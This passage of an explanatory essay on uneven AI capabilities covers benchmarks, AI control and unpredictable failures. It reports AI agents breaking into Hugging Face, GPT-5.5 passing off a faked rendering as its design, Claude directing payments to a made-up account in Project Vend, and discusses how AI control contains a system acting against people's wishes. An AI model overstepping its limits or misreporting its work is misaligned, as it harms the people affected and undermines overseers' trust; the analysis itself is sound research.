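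A second AI can help, but it is most useful when it doesn't share the first one's weakness. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents tended to overrate their own work, so the researchers added an AI critic that inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. This generally improved the results. But when they tried to replace the human judges with an AI, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety explains that judging the work requires opening the files in professional software, which AI agents also do badly.

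Needing human help is still an obstacle for a system acting against people's wishes, because a helper may refuse, become suspicious or leave a record. Toner tentatively argues that it would be good news for AI control if AI keeps needing people. AI control is an approach that uses monitoring and restrictions to contain systems nobody fully trusts.

This protection could disappear quickly. In the example, the system's chance of success rises from 18% to 90% when one ability improves, because the other ten are already in place. If the gap closes as fast as those on BabyVision and ARC-AGI-3 did, people may have little time to prepare.

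### Power without common sense

Morris and colleagues also describe the "Golem Problem", named after the clay creature of legend. A system with superhuman skill in coding or science, but little awareness of its situation, might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. In this case the weakness adds to the danger, because the system keeps its skills but lacks the judgement that would have stopped it.

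Toner gives a harmless example from Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. It could choose the stock, set prices and chat with customers. When someone offered $100 for drinks worth $15, it showed little interest. It sometimes told customers to send payment to an account it had made up, and after staff began asking for tungsten cubes, it sold metal objects at a loss. Claude had the skills to run the shop but lacked ordinary business sense. The experiment used a 2025 model, and current ones may do better.

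The incidents that worried people in 2026 are harder to explain this way. OpenAI's agents had the relevant knowledge when they broke into Hugging Face in July. "Common sense" can mean knowing how the world works, which infant tests are meant to measure, or respecting limits that nobody has spelled out. If the agents lacked common sense, it was probably the second kind. If LeCun is right to blame the sandboxes, the people who built the sandboxes also showed poor judgment.

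Researchers could ask the same model, outside the task, whether it may break into another company's computers to reach its goal. Any leading model would very probably answer no. If so, it had learned the rule but failed to apply it, either because it didn't recognise the situation or because its training had rewarded finishing the job. Similarly, in the story of the mouldy crisps, GPT-4o often failed to use its knowledge of the shopper.

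A smaller case comes from Mazeika and colleagues' freelance projects, one of which asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on that model. The Center for AI Safety calls the picture faked, and a judge who didn't open the 3D file would have missed the problem. GPT-5.5 may not have understood that the picture had to show the actual design. But training that rewards work for looking good could produce the same behaviour in a model that did understand the brief.

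Why agents overstep affects what we should expect from better models. If they do it because they don't understand what people want, more capable models should overstep less, but if they do it because training rewards results, more capable models may overstep more successfully. These two incidents can't settle which explanation is right, but they suggest that an agent could pass every infant test and still cause the same trouble.

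In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that the words people use for AI also shape how they respond to it. If they call AI a tool, governments might regulate it like a medical device or a car. If they call it an agent that could go "rogue", governments are more likely to restrict the computing power that companies use for training. The break-in at Hugging Face could be described as a product defect or as an agent's disobedience, and much of the evidence would fit either description.

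### Trusting the wrong answers

People can also cause harm by relying on an uneven system for tasks it does poorly. Morris and colleagues worry that users will overestimate AI's weakest abilities because its best ones are so impressive.

Mitchell thinks the deeper problem is that AI failures are hard to predict. Her example is a word problem from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Every model in the study did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one. Those models are old, and current ones may well ignore the detail about size, but a user can't know in advance which detail will cause the next mistake.

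*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes such errors as "local" and "opaque". A model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, so a user who checks the first answer learns little about the second. The consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on a familiar-looking business problem faced the same difficulty.

Prunty and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than the average score. They compare a model to a high jumper, whose next result is much easier to predict if we know that the athlete can clear two metres than if we know only that the athlete cleared 85% of past jumps. A weaker system that always fails on the same kind of task can be safer to use than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people know when to take over. On this view, unevenness is manageable if users know accurately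 where the system is strong and weak. Infant tests could help to find a robot's weaknesses, for instance by showing that it loses track of things behind other objects.

### Watching the floor and the peaks

A model's "floor", as Morris and colleagues use the term, is the general level below which its abilities don't fall. They think a rising floor makes dangerous peaks more likely, because complicated harms rarely depend on one skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning as well as specialist knowledge. But they warn that anyone who watches only the floor may miss a sudden peak in one ability.

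Anthropic's results for two successive models show how uneven a single step forward can be. The company announced the newer one on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Fable* lists these scores:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a computer | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| Questions from many academic fields, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% |
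| Reading charts | 44.8% | 73.4% |
| Controlling simulated robots | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% |

Someone who followed only the first two tests would have seen steady progress and missed the jump in robot control. Part of the contrast arises because a model that already scores 83.5% has less room to improve. Even so, a general score would have been a poor predictor of that gain.

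Whether a system's strongest or weakest ability is the better warning sign depends on the danger. Coey points out that the best case matters most when one success is enough, as with a new drug. An attacker likewise needs only one working exploit, so the better warning sign for misuse is the system's peak in the relevant skill. For a system that might carry out a long plan alone, it is the weakest ability that the plan requires.

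Toner adds that uneven progress also affects defence. If all abilities rose together, people could wait for AI to become good enough to help with safety research or computer security. If abilities arrive in an unpredictable order, it makes sense to push those uses forward now, so that they don't lag behind the dangerous ones.

The Remote Labor Index is some of the best evidence on how broad AI's abilities have become. The projects span 23 kinds of work, and most require an agent to combine several skills. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic. Of the work submitted, 35.7% was incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and in some sets of pictures a house looked different from one view to the next.

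By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, though *Import AI 464* reported 16.1% at the time (Clark, 2026). Four months later, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Some of the rise up to July came from a better set-up, in which the Center for AI Safety gave each agent over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and the critic described above. But the three models tested with this set-up scored between 6.3% and 15.8%, so the differences between models were large too.

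An average of 41.3% could mean that the model succeeds on about two-fifths of projects in every field, or that its profile is uneven and it succeeds on nearly all projects in some fields and almost none in the rest. The index also leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to a client. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

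In two tests, Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the work as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then took the top two places on Epoch's general capability index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard for an employee. The leading models probably still depend on people for much of this work.
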